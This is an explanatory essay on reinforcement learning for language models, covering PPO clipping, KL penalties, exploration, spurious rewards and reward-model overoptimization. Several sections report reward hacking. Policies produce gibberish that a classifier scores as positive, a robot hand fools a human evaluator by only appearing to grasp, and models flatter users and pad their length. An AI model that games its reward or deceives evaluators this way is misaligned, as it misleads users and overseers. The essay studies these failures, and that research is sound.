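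Clipping can turn an otherwise harmless mismatch into a failure. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a task that any working algorithm should master within a few steps. The reward was minus the length of the answer, so the model only had to learn to stop immediately. It failed to learn this in 100 steps when the trainer used 32-bit numbers and the generator used a less precise 16-bit format.

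Hugging Face calls the cause phantom clipping. If rounding raises a token's log probability by 0.25, its ratio is 1.28, as if training had already made the token 28% more likely. If the token's advantage is positive, PPO then clips it out of the update, even though the policy hasn't changed. At the third step, PPO was clipping 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% when the number formats matched. Raising ε to 10, which in effect switches clipping off, restored learning although the mismatch remained. Matching the formats also worked. The task is too simple to show that developers can do without a limit, and Hugging Face warns that harder tasks may need one.

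These experiments suggest that the limit should be measured from the probabilities the generator actually used. When Qi and colleagues switched to recalculated ones, an otherwise stable method collapsed. This need not contradict Li, Wu and Shen, who centre the limit on another policy, because their substitute has newer weights, whereas Qi and colleagues' recalculation keeps the same weights and changes only the software. Skipping the recalculation also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter. Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, already works this way. According to its documentation page *PPO*, it clips the ratio between the model in training and the sampler at 0.8 and 1.2.

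Researchers disagree about capping large importance weights, another common repair. Qi and colleagues found that capping made training collapse sooner, which they blame on the loss of signal from rare tokens. In the VeXact experiments, capping helped when the team also discarded whole answers with a large total mismatch, and this combination came close to the results with no mismatch. Both findings may be right, because the methods differ in which ratio they cap and what else they filter.

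Developers have chosen different rules. *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* reports that MiniMax-M2.5 caps the ratio and GLM-5 drops text whose ratio falls outside a window. DeepSeek-V3.2 drops an answer with a negative advantage if its average log ratio is too large. All three rules bias the update, which developers accept in return for stability.

### A ratio is a poor measure of change

PPO has a further problem with language, which would remain if every sample were fresh and every program exact. Its ratio shows how much a token's probability has changed relative to where it started, so the same limit means very different things for rare and common tokens. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two changes:

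| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's response at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, positive advantage | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.00099 | Clips it |
| Common, negative advantage | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Lets it pass |

The second change moves about 190 times as much probability as the first, yet only the first triggers the limit. Total variation at a given point equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over all tokens the old policy might choose. PPO estimates this average from the one token it sampled. In a game with a handful of actions, an action seldom has a probability as low as 0.00001, so the estimate may be good enough. But Hugging Face's small Qwen3 model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and nearly all of them are improbable at any given point.

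In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. Removing clipping for tokens below 0.1 made learning considerably faster. Such tokens often appear where the model is unsure how to continue, so clipping was limiting some of the most informative updates.

### Three repairs

DAPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. Its developers wanted to give unlikely tokens more room to grow, because the model's answers were becoming too uniform. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012. A token that starts above about 0.83 could not reach the old upper limit, since no probability can exceed 1.

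This is a small change to a rule that restricts rare tokens far too tightly, and the lower limit may matter more than the upper one. Qi and colleagues got the best results by removing both limits for rare tokens. When they removed only the upper limit, the model kept giving varied answers but learned hardly any faster. When they removed only the lower limit, the model learned much faster early on, but its answers then lost their variety and its performance fell.

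Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the product of the token ratios into their geometric mean, so that long answers don't produce extreme values. GSPO then keeps or drops the whole answer, which suits a reward given to the whole answer. The mean also helps when two programs compute different probabilities for the same tokens, because random differences partly cancel out.

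The mean varies so little that its limits have to be very narrow. The Qwen team set them 0.03% below 1 and 0.04% above it. In the team's experiments, GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which is another reason not to judge a limit by how often it takes effect. But GSPO doesn't prevent large shifts in a single token's probability. In a 1,000-token answer, a fall in one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 changes the mean by only about 0.02%.

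Qi and colleagues' own method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), measures the shift directly. It keeps PPO's rule that a token drops out only if it has moved in the direction its advantage favours, but the limit applies to the total variation D between the old and new policies. Storing the probabilities of the full vocabulary at every step would take too much memory, so the simplest version counts only the sampled token:

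D ≈ |μ(a | s) − π(a | s)|

This estimate subtracts the two probabilities that PPO's ratio divides. It can miss probability that moves between tokens other than the sampled one, but a more detailed version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's limits in five large experiments on mathematics and stayed stable where competing methods often collapsed. It also outperformed GRPO in two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model, so the advantage isn't confined to verifiable rewards. The results come from DPPO's inventors, but the smaller experiments, which change one limit at a time, support their explanation.

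Deep RL researchers' warning about large updates therefore does apply to language models, at least under modern training conditions. The mistake inherited from deep RL was in how to measure an update's size, though the field also had better measures. In 2015, TRPO limited the divergence between whole policies. By 2020, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers had noticed similar problems with PPO's ratio in conventional RL and proposed limits based on KL divergence. The mistake did very little harm to early RLHF, if Ahmadian and colleagues' results are typical, but it slowed the later training of reasoning models.

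### Why have a KL penalty?

Even if each update is perfectly limited, the policy can drift any distance over a long run. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for penalizing this drift. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's answers varied. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their story experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

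The second reason applies only to a learned reward model, because a program that compares a final answer with the correct one works just as well on unfamiliar text. Liu and colleagues made this argument in 2025 when they left the penalty out of Dr. GRPO. DAPO, which also removed the penalty, added that a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement makes little sense.

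Removing the KL penalty also saves memory, because the reference model is no longer needed. If verifiable rewards replace the reward model and a group average replaces the value network, the policy is the only one of PPO's four networks that remains.

The case for removing the KL penalty is weaker when the starting model is already good at the task. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers who developed ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs, argued that recipes without the penalty had succeeded mostly on models with no supervised fine-tuning. Their own model could already write coherent reasoning, and they found that a KL penalty helped keep its training stable and its answers varied. To prevent the penalty from eventually stopping progress, they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. DeepSeek did the same every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero, with a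 KL coefficient of only 0.001. With these replacements, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total, much as clipping does over shorter periods.

RLHF with a learned reward model still commonly includes the penalty because all the original reasons for it apply. The right strength depends on the method as well as the model. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several answers and imitates only the best. As they increased the penalty's weight, β, RAFT achieved lower reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference model. The penalty had changed which answer ranked first, and RAFT learns only from that answer.

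Some developers, including DeepSeek, now choose the penalty's strength separately for each kind of task. DeepSeek's 2025 report on V3.2 says that mathematics in particular can benefit from a weak penalty or none at all.

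## Is exploration the bottleneck, as it is in games?

One of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the KL penalty was that it keeps answers varied. Deep RL has a more direct tool for this, the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A Pong agent that moves up or down with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. If it moves up 99% of the time, its entropy is 0.06 nats. The entropy bonus adds c · H to the reward, where H is the entropy and c is a small number such as 0.01, so the agent gets slightly more reward when its action probabilities are more even.

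A new game agent needs this push because it starts with no knowledge of which moves work and can easily settle on a poor strategy. Suppose its first reward is ten correct moves away, with two options at each move. Random play reaches it once in 1,024 episodes on average, and if the reward is twenty moves away, about once in a million. Training on the first successful episode then makes every move in it more likely, including the useless ones. If the agent stops trying alternatives at that point, it never learns which moves were useless.

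A pretrained language model, by contrast, starts out far better than random. GPT-2, the model Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A policy that chose tokens at random would write the two tokens of "Canberra" once in 2.5 billion attempts on average. The chatbot in the earlier example writes them three times in ten. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt as well as the pretrained weights, since few tokens make sense after "The capital of Australia is".

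### What happened when randomness replaced the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested an entropy bonus on such a model. Their policy continued excerpts from novels by 24 tokens, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive the text was. They trained one policy without the KL penalty and another that replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus targeting 30 nats.

In the published samples, the first policy followed every excerpt with the same words, starting "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The second wrote more varied nonsense, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both reached an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to the classifier assigning a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

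Both policies found reward easily, but they found it in text that no reviewer would write, where the classifier's scores were useless. The bonus only made the nonsense less repetitive. The target was not extreme, either. If it covers the whole continuation, as the team's KL figures do, it equals about 3.5 equally likely choices per token.

A line of algebra shows what was missing. With ρ for the original model, the KL penalty splits into two parts:

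−β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = β · H(π) + β · E[log ρ(y | x)]

The first part is an entropy bonus. The second pays the policy for writing text to which the original model gives a high probability, and the test removed it. The two objectives have different best policies:

| Objective | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Reward plus entropy bonus | π(y \| x) ∝ e^(r/β) |
| Reward minus KL penalty | π(y \| x) ∝ ρ(y \| x) · e^(r/β) |

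The upper formula treats all continuations with the same reward alike, and there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so even if the classifier scores only a tiny share of the gibberish as cheerful, that share vastly outnumbers the cheerful English. Undirected randomness works for a Pong player because every move is legal and the player can learn from most of them. When a model chooses each token from 50,000 options, undirected randomness mostly produces gibberish. The early teams avoided this mistake by keeping the KL penalty.

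### Counting attempts

A model's text can be sensible but still too conventional. Solving a hard problem may require an approach the model would almost never try, and researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can find one.

Both sides use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of them:

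pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 0.53.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
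| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern across mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
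|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was far better on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than its base model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, another trained model solved 19 at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and it wrote at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results showed the same trend, and there it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

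They argue that pretraining makes exploration easy by steering the model towards reasonable answers, but also confines the model to them. An answer far from these is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back. Atari agents and AlphaGo Zero started without such habits and kept improving with no obvious upper limit.

Overfitting to a small set of training problems may also have contributed to the decline in the table. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems.

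### The replies

NVIDIA's ProRL project reached the opposite conclusion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarizes it as finding that long training can make some problems solvable that the base model failed under extensive sampling. In the other project, more training narrowed the range of solvable problems, and the data may explain part of the difference. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a related NVIDIA report, describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

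The largest gain in the same report, 54.8 points, was on logic puzzles, but the starting model had failed even easy ones because it put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. That error can make a model fail however many times it tries, so some of the gain may come from learning the right tag, which is not a new way to reason. On the harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

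Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings, so they knew everything in its training data. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the last letter. For the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step.

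On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at the single rules. Valid shortcuts became common later and overtook the single rules after about 12,500 training iterations.

Rejection fine-tuning, a rival to GRPO, imitates only the successful answers. It improved faster at first but then stalled, although it tried plenty of shortcuts, most of them invalid. If two answers in eight succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and five of the failures, rejection fine-tuning copies the step with the rest of the successful answer. GRPO discourages the step because the five failures outweigh the one success. Too little exploration was evidently not the problem, since rejection fine-tuning explored a lot and learned the wrong things from it.

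The team then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO training, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that it had never needed in training, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

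The starting models had already learned every rule, and only the length limit kept them from solving these problems. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into procedures the model had almost never produced, but not that it can supply a missing idea. In a further test, shortcuts hardly appeared unless the pretraining data contained whole chains of reductions, even when single reductions were just as frequent.

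Much of the dispute is about what should count as new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so any solution is "already there" in a sense, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce it. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The whole solution then has a probability of one in a million, and 1,024 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 1 in 2, the solution appears in one of every eight attempts on average, and pass@16 is 88%. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that it practically could not solve before.

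This works only if training rewards the model for practising the steps. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process twice.

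Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The new method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. But the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve. The result is better evidence that ordinary training gets stuck on the hardest problems than that reinforcement learning can solve them without outside help.

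Models solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which rules out the crudest sceptical view, that a language model can only repeat solutions people have already written. But the solutions alone don't show how much of the success came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining, tools or the number of attempts. Finding out would require testing the same model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with as many attempts.

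In *Lecture 5* of his 2026 course, Lambert still lists as an open question whether training discovers abilities or elicits them. He also notes that training for reasoning seems to have become practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards. If a model never succeeds at a task, training has no success to reinforce, so in this respect exploration is a bottleneck for language models too. Better pretraining has done more to relieve it than any bonus for randomness.

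### When the answers become too alike

Even a model that starts with varied answers tends to lose that variety. Successful answers are mostly ones that were already fairly likely, and each update makes them more likely and the rest less likely. Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" when entropy, a measure of this variety, falls rapidly early in training. The collapse is especially harmful with GRPO, which learns by comparing answers to the same prompt and has nothing to compare if all 16 are the same.

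The NVIDIA team tested several remedies on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Remedy | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling temperature | 1.2 instead of 0.6 | Steadier training and higher reward in the end, but entropy kept falling |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 1.4 | Less collapse and the best test scores of the limits tried |
| KL penalty | Coefficient of 0.0001 | Less collapse and more stable training |
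| Adaptive entropy bonus | On or off as needed to hold a target entropy | Less collapse, but the target needs careful tuning |
| Dynamic sampling | Skip prompts that the model always or never solves | Faster improvement |

Temperature changes how likely the model is to pick its most probable token when it generates text. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.2 makes them about 0.86 and 0.14, and a temperature of 0.6 makes them about 0.97 and 0.03. The higher temperature still worked better late in training, when the model is already good and practitioners conventionally favour a lower one. The final recipe combined all of these remedies except the entropy bonus.

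Higher entropy did not always improve results. When the team tightened the lower clipping limit from 0.8 to 0.9, the model's answers became more varied but its scores got worse. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Lost variety therefore explains some of the narrowing, but sampling more randomly doesn't restore good approaches that the model has stopped using.

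The two teams disagree about the KL penalty. Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. NVIDIA used a coefficient one-tenth that size and periodically replaced the reference model, so its penalty constrained the policy far less.

By 2026, the common remedies relied more on choosing problems than on adding randomness. Lambert still calls entropy collapse a first-class research problem, but says the recipes are mature enough for wide use. Many developers sample several answers to each prompt before training and keep the prompts that the model solves about 20% to 80% of the time. With eight answers per prompt, all eight fail in only 17% of groups if the model solves the problem 20% of the time, compared with 85% if it solves it 2% of the time. Some developers also drop any group in which all answers pass or all fail, then refill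 the batch. DAPO, which works this way, needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other methods in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a base model can already solve most of the problems in a test, training might raise its score without teaching it anything about them. Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong one raised it by 24.1.

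The same rewards often did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Unlike those models, the Qwen model often reasoned by writing out code, even though it could not run it. Training made this more common, and answers that included such code were more often right.

A random reward favours no answer on average, so the bias must have come from the algorithm. Shao, Li and colleagues traced it to clipping, which holds back rare tokens far more than common ones. The result resembles that of Choshen and colleagues' constant-reward experiment in translation, though the mechanism differed.

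*Mirage or Method?* (2026) examined when three surprising claims of this kind hold: that one training example can be as effective as a whole dataset, that rewards need not be accurate, and that training on wrong answers alone can match more elaborate methods. Many of these results appeared only when the base model already had a high pass@k on the task. On harder tasks, the model learned little from the shortcuts, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked.

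A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model has explored. If random rewards also raise the score on a benchmark, much of the gain there may come from behaviors the model already had, so a result on an unfamiliar task is better evidence of exploration.

### Tree search and self-play

Exploration methods go beyond temperature and entropy bonuses. Yang and colleagues' survey also covers curricula, intrinsic motivation (rewards for reaching something new) and tree search, the method behind AlphaGo.

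Tree search lets a Go program explore in a much more directed way than playing random moves. Before each move, the policy suggests a few promising options, the critic scores the positions they lead to, and the search spends more time on the branches that look best. The resulting move is usually better than the policy's first choice. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, trained its policy to imitate the search's choices, so the next search started from a better policy.

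AlphaGo Zero also played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. It won about half its games and always had both wins and losses to learn from. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so a model can fail every attempt at the hardest ones throughout training.

DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and listed it among the unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report. The team had the model divide its answers into steps, used a critic to guide a search over those steps, and trained both the model and the critic on the answers the search found. The team gave two reasons for the failure. First, a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while a text has vastly more possible continuations. When the team limited how many continuations could be tried at each point, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.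 Second, the critic guided every step and was hard to train. Kazemnejad and colleagues' measurements make the second reason plausible, since their critics could barely pick the best of five next steps.

DeepSeek did find that search with a pretrained critic could improve answers at inference time, but it failed to reproduce AlphaGo's cycle, in which search and the policy repeatedly improve each other.

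Search has worked much better on formal proofs, which are written in a language that a computer can check. Lean, the best-known checker, rejects an invalid step at once and lists what remains to be proved after a valid one. The critic still has to estimate which steps are promising, but Lean checks whether they are correct. DeepSeek had used tree search successfully in this setting in August 2024, five months before the R1 report. Its DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 rewarded the search for reaching new proof states, a form of intrinsic motivation.

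Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the reinforcement learning algorithm of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. While working on these problems, it generated variations of them and trained on the ones it could prove or disprove until it found a full solution. The variations served the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in a game, because they gave the system problems it could sometimes solve.

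*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, brings self-play to ordinary language models in a similar way. One model both invents programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a Python program checks the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a task it always or never solves, and the most reward for one it solves only occasionally.

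## Did lessons about reward design carry over?

The policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty produced nonsense that a classifier scored as very positive. Deep RL researchers would have recognized this pattern, since agents trained on a flawed reward tend to exploit the flaw. The lesson also holds for language models, and the first RLHF teams knew it from seeing an agent do this in Pong.

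In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Early comparisons show only a beginner's play, so a reward model trained on them captures only part of what good play requires. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning.

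Stiennon and colleagues measured the same effect in language. They trained several policies against one early reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. People then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, human preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. ROUGE, a formula that counts the overlap between a summary and a reference, failed in a similar way, so the problem isn't confined to learned rewards.

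### How far can a policy follow a reward model?

Tracing this curve many times with human judgments is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels, optimized a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold model's score as the policy changed.

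They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A high α means the gold score rises quickly at first, and a high β means the proxy soon becomes misleading. The two constants determine the peak of each curve and the point at which the policy is no better than at the start.

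| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. The team was surprised that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

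Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curves by two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's score. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This noise reduces the gain but never reverses it. The reversal comes from the second kind of error, which appears when the policy writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model keeps rewarding length even after extra length stops helping.

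*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to DPO and its relatives. It found that they over-optimize too, even though they train no separate reward model, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula probably has no deeper meaning.

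Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization cannot raise the limit and may do harm. The team tested the predicted effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose in line with √log M, which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation, though log M fitted almost as well. This slow growth is discouraging for developers who hope to fix a reward model with more data, since 500 times as many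 comparisons raise √log M by only about 40%.

The limit assumes, however, that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when the developer collects new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues recommended. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Why the reward model stayed frozen

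In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues still applied the lesson from Pong, collecting comparisons of the current policy's output throughout training and retraining the reward model 19 times. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the same number of comparisons from the original model at least 64% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71%). On news articles, the figure was 65%. Fresh feedback made no difference for story continuations, which needed only a simple change of style.

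The team nevertheless recommended giving it up, for three reasons. The system combined data collection, reward model training and reinforcement learning, so a bug in one part stopped everything. Researchers could not easily change one part while the others were running. And by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

The third problem showed in how much the models copied. The Reddit model copied whole sentences from its source text 71% of the time, and the news model 98%. Labellers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers in a hurry may have rewarded it because checking for copied text is a quick way to judge accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say that collecting data during training made this harder to notice.

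As a compromise, they proposed collecting a large batch of comparisons, training a policy against a frozen reward model, and then collecting another batch from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way and also trained their labellers closely. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had given up fresher feedback to get better feedback, which was reasonable given how bad the earlier labels had been.

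Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idea of what a developer loses by never collecting the second batch. If the developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the stages add up to

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single reward model peaks, four stages would give about 2.4 times as much gain. This estimate is surely too optimistic, since it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and the team did not test it. But it supports the same conclusion as the Pong result. Many developers outside the large laboratories could not collect a second batch of comparisons, because they trained on public datasets and had no labellers.

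The inherited lesson was correct, but problems arose because developers applied only half of it. They limited the damage with a KL penalty and early stopping but seldom refreshed the reward during a run. More recent work has returned to updating the reward during training. Yang and colleagues describe Cooper, which trains the policy and the reward model together so that the policy doesn't face a fixed target.

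### Length and flattery

Stiennon and colleagues found the best-known reward error, a bias toward length, in their own reward model. They asked people to make small improvements to summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, though length explained only about a third of the largest model's advantage over supervised learning. Gao and colleagues later mentioned that optimized policies in the InstructGPT setting sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

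*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Length is only one of the easy features a model can exploit. DeepSeek addressed length bias through the data instead, building the 66,000 preference pairs described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still cites new remedies for length bias from 2025, five years after Stiennon and colleagues measured it.

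Flattery is harder to correct because the error starts with people's preferences. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

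Neither a more accurate reward model nor more comparisons would solve this, because both would still reproduce what people prefer. The problem had also appeared in deep RL. In OpenAI's early work on human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, which fooled the person watching. Gao and colleagues cite this example as a kind of error that their experiments cannot measure, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

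### Rewards for single steps

When success is rare, deep RL researchers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. When Christiano and colleagues trained Ant, a simulated walking robot, they asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. This worked better than feedback computed from the task's true reward, although that reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a standard method.

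A badly chosen bonus can also teach an agent to collect the bonus and neglect the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this. The developer assigns each state a potential Φ(s) and pays the agent for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1 and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting potential, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

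*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to language models. It suggests using the fraction of valid reasoning steps as the potential, and concludes that the guarantee makes step rewards a principled choice. But the guarantee fails if the developer does not reset the potential to 0 at the end. Suppose approach A is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts half its steps, while approach B is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts all its steps. Without the reset, A earns an average reward of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and B earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so training favours B, the worse approach.

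A bonus that satisfies the guarantee can reduce noise, but it cannot change which answers are best. From any point in the answer, the reward still to come is the final result minus Φ(s), the same as the policy would get if a critic used Φ(s) as its baseline.

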